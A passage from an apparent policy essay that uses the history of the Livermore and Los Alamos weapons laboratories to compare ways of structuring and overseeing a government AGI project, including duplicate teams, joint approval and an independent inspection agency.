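The case for Livermore became stronger in 1956, when the Navy wanted a missile small enough to fit in a submarine. Teller promised a much lighter warhead than existing ones, while Los Alamos was more cautious about what was possible. Livermore built the warhead, and it went to sea on Polaris missiles in 1960. Los Alamos might eventually have managed something similar, so Livermore probably just made it happen sooner. But engineers later discovered that a safety device in many of the warheads could jam and prevent them from exploding.

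The two laboratories have also reviewed each other's work. This became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests. Scientists now have to judge from calculations and smaller experiments whether an old warhead still works, and a second team with its own computer models can challenge that judgement. An AI project would have a similar need for a second team if nobody could safely test a dangerous model under real conditions.

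Duplication also gave spies a second target. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that both laboratories had serious cases of foreign intelligence agencies obtaining secrets from insiders. He didn't say whether two laboratories lost more secrets than one would have. They may not have, since a single laboratory would have employed more people than either of the two did.

Livermore is good evidence that a second team can find things the first one misses, though it also brought early failures and extra spending. It is poor evidence about preventing a seizure of power, because the government split only the engineering. The Atomic Energy Commission funded both laboratories and could give orders to both.

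### Dividing authority but not engineering

A government worried about coups might want the opposite of Livermore, with one engineering team controlled by several independent authorities. Joint approval comes closest of the designs below.

| Design | Speed | Security | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided project | Fastest, with all the compute and staff together | One main target, but a theft would lose the best system | Weak unless outsiders can inspect it |
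| Duplicate projects | About 5 months slower with two and 8 with three, counting compute alone | Several sets of weights to protect | Best, if rivals get access and don't share suppliers |
| Divided functions | Little compute lost, but slow repairs and transfers | Fewer weights to protect, but new weak points between agencies | Mixed, because each agency sees only its own part |
| Joint approval | Small delay if it covers only major decisions | Like one project, with more protection against a lone insider | Depends on what the approvers know |

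These ratings are judgements, except for the delays calculated from compute. Divided functions seem to offer the worst trade-off in daily work, because the parts of a training project depend closely on each other. Duplicate projects detect errors best but need the most resources. Joint approval needs few, but officials who understand only what the engineers tell them will approve almost anything.

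The United States tried a form of split control with its early atomic weapons. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, held the bombs, and the armed forces could get them only on the president's order. This didn't interfere with the engineering at Los Alamos. But officers argued that a transfer would take too long in a surprise attack, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the weapons. Leaders who believed they were in a race for AGI would face the same pressure to remove a safeguard that slowed them down.

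Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress make the safeguard harder to remove by giving a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models or the expansion of what a system may do. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such checks would hold. In the Forethought paper, they point out that checks inside a merged project are a matter of policy, whereas competing companies have to restrain one another to survive. They ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules.

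One answer is to give the people who approve decisions their own technical capacity. A separate inspection agency could have a tenth of the compute, its own model and full access to the main project's training data. On the earlier assumptions, this would slow the main project by less than a month, and a six-day review before each major release would add little further delay. The inspectors would have to report to Congress or the courts as well as to the president.
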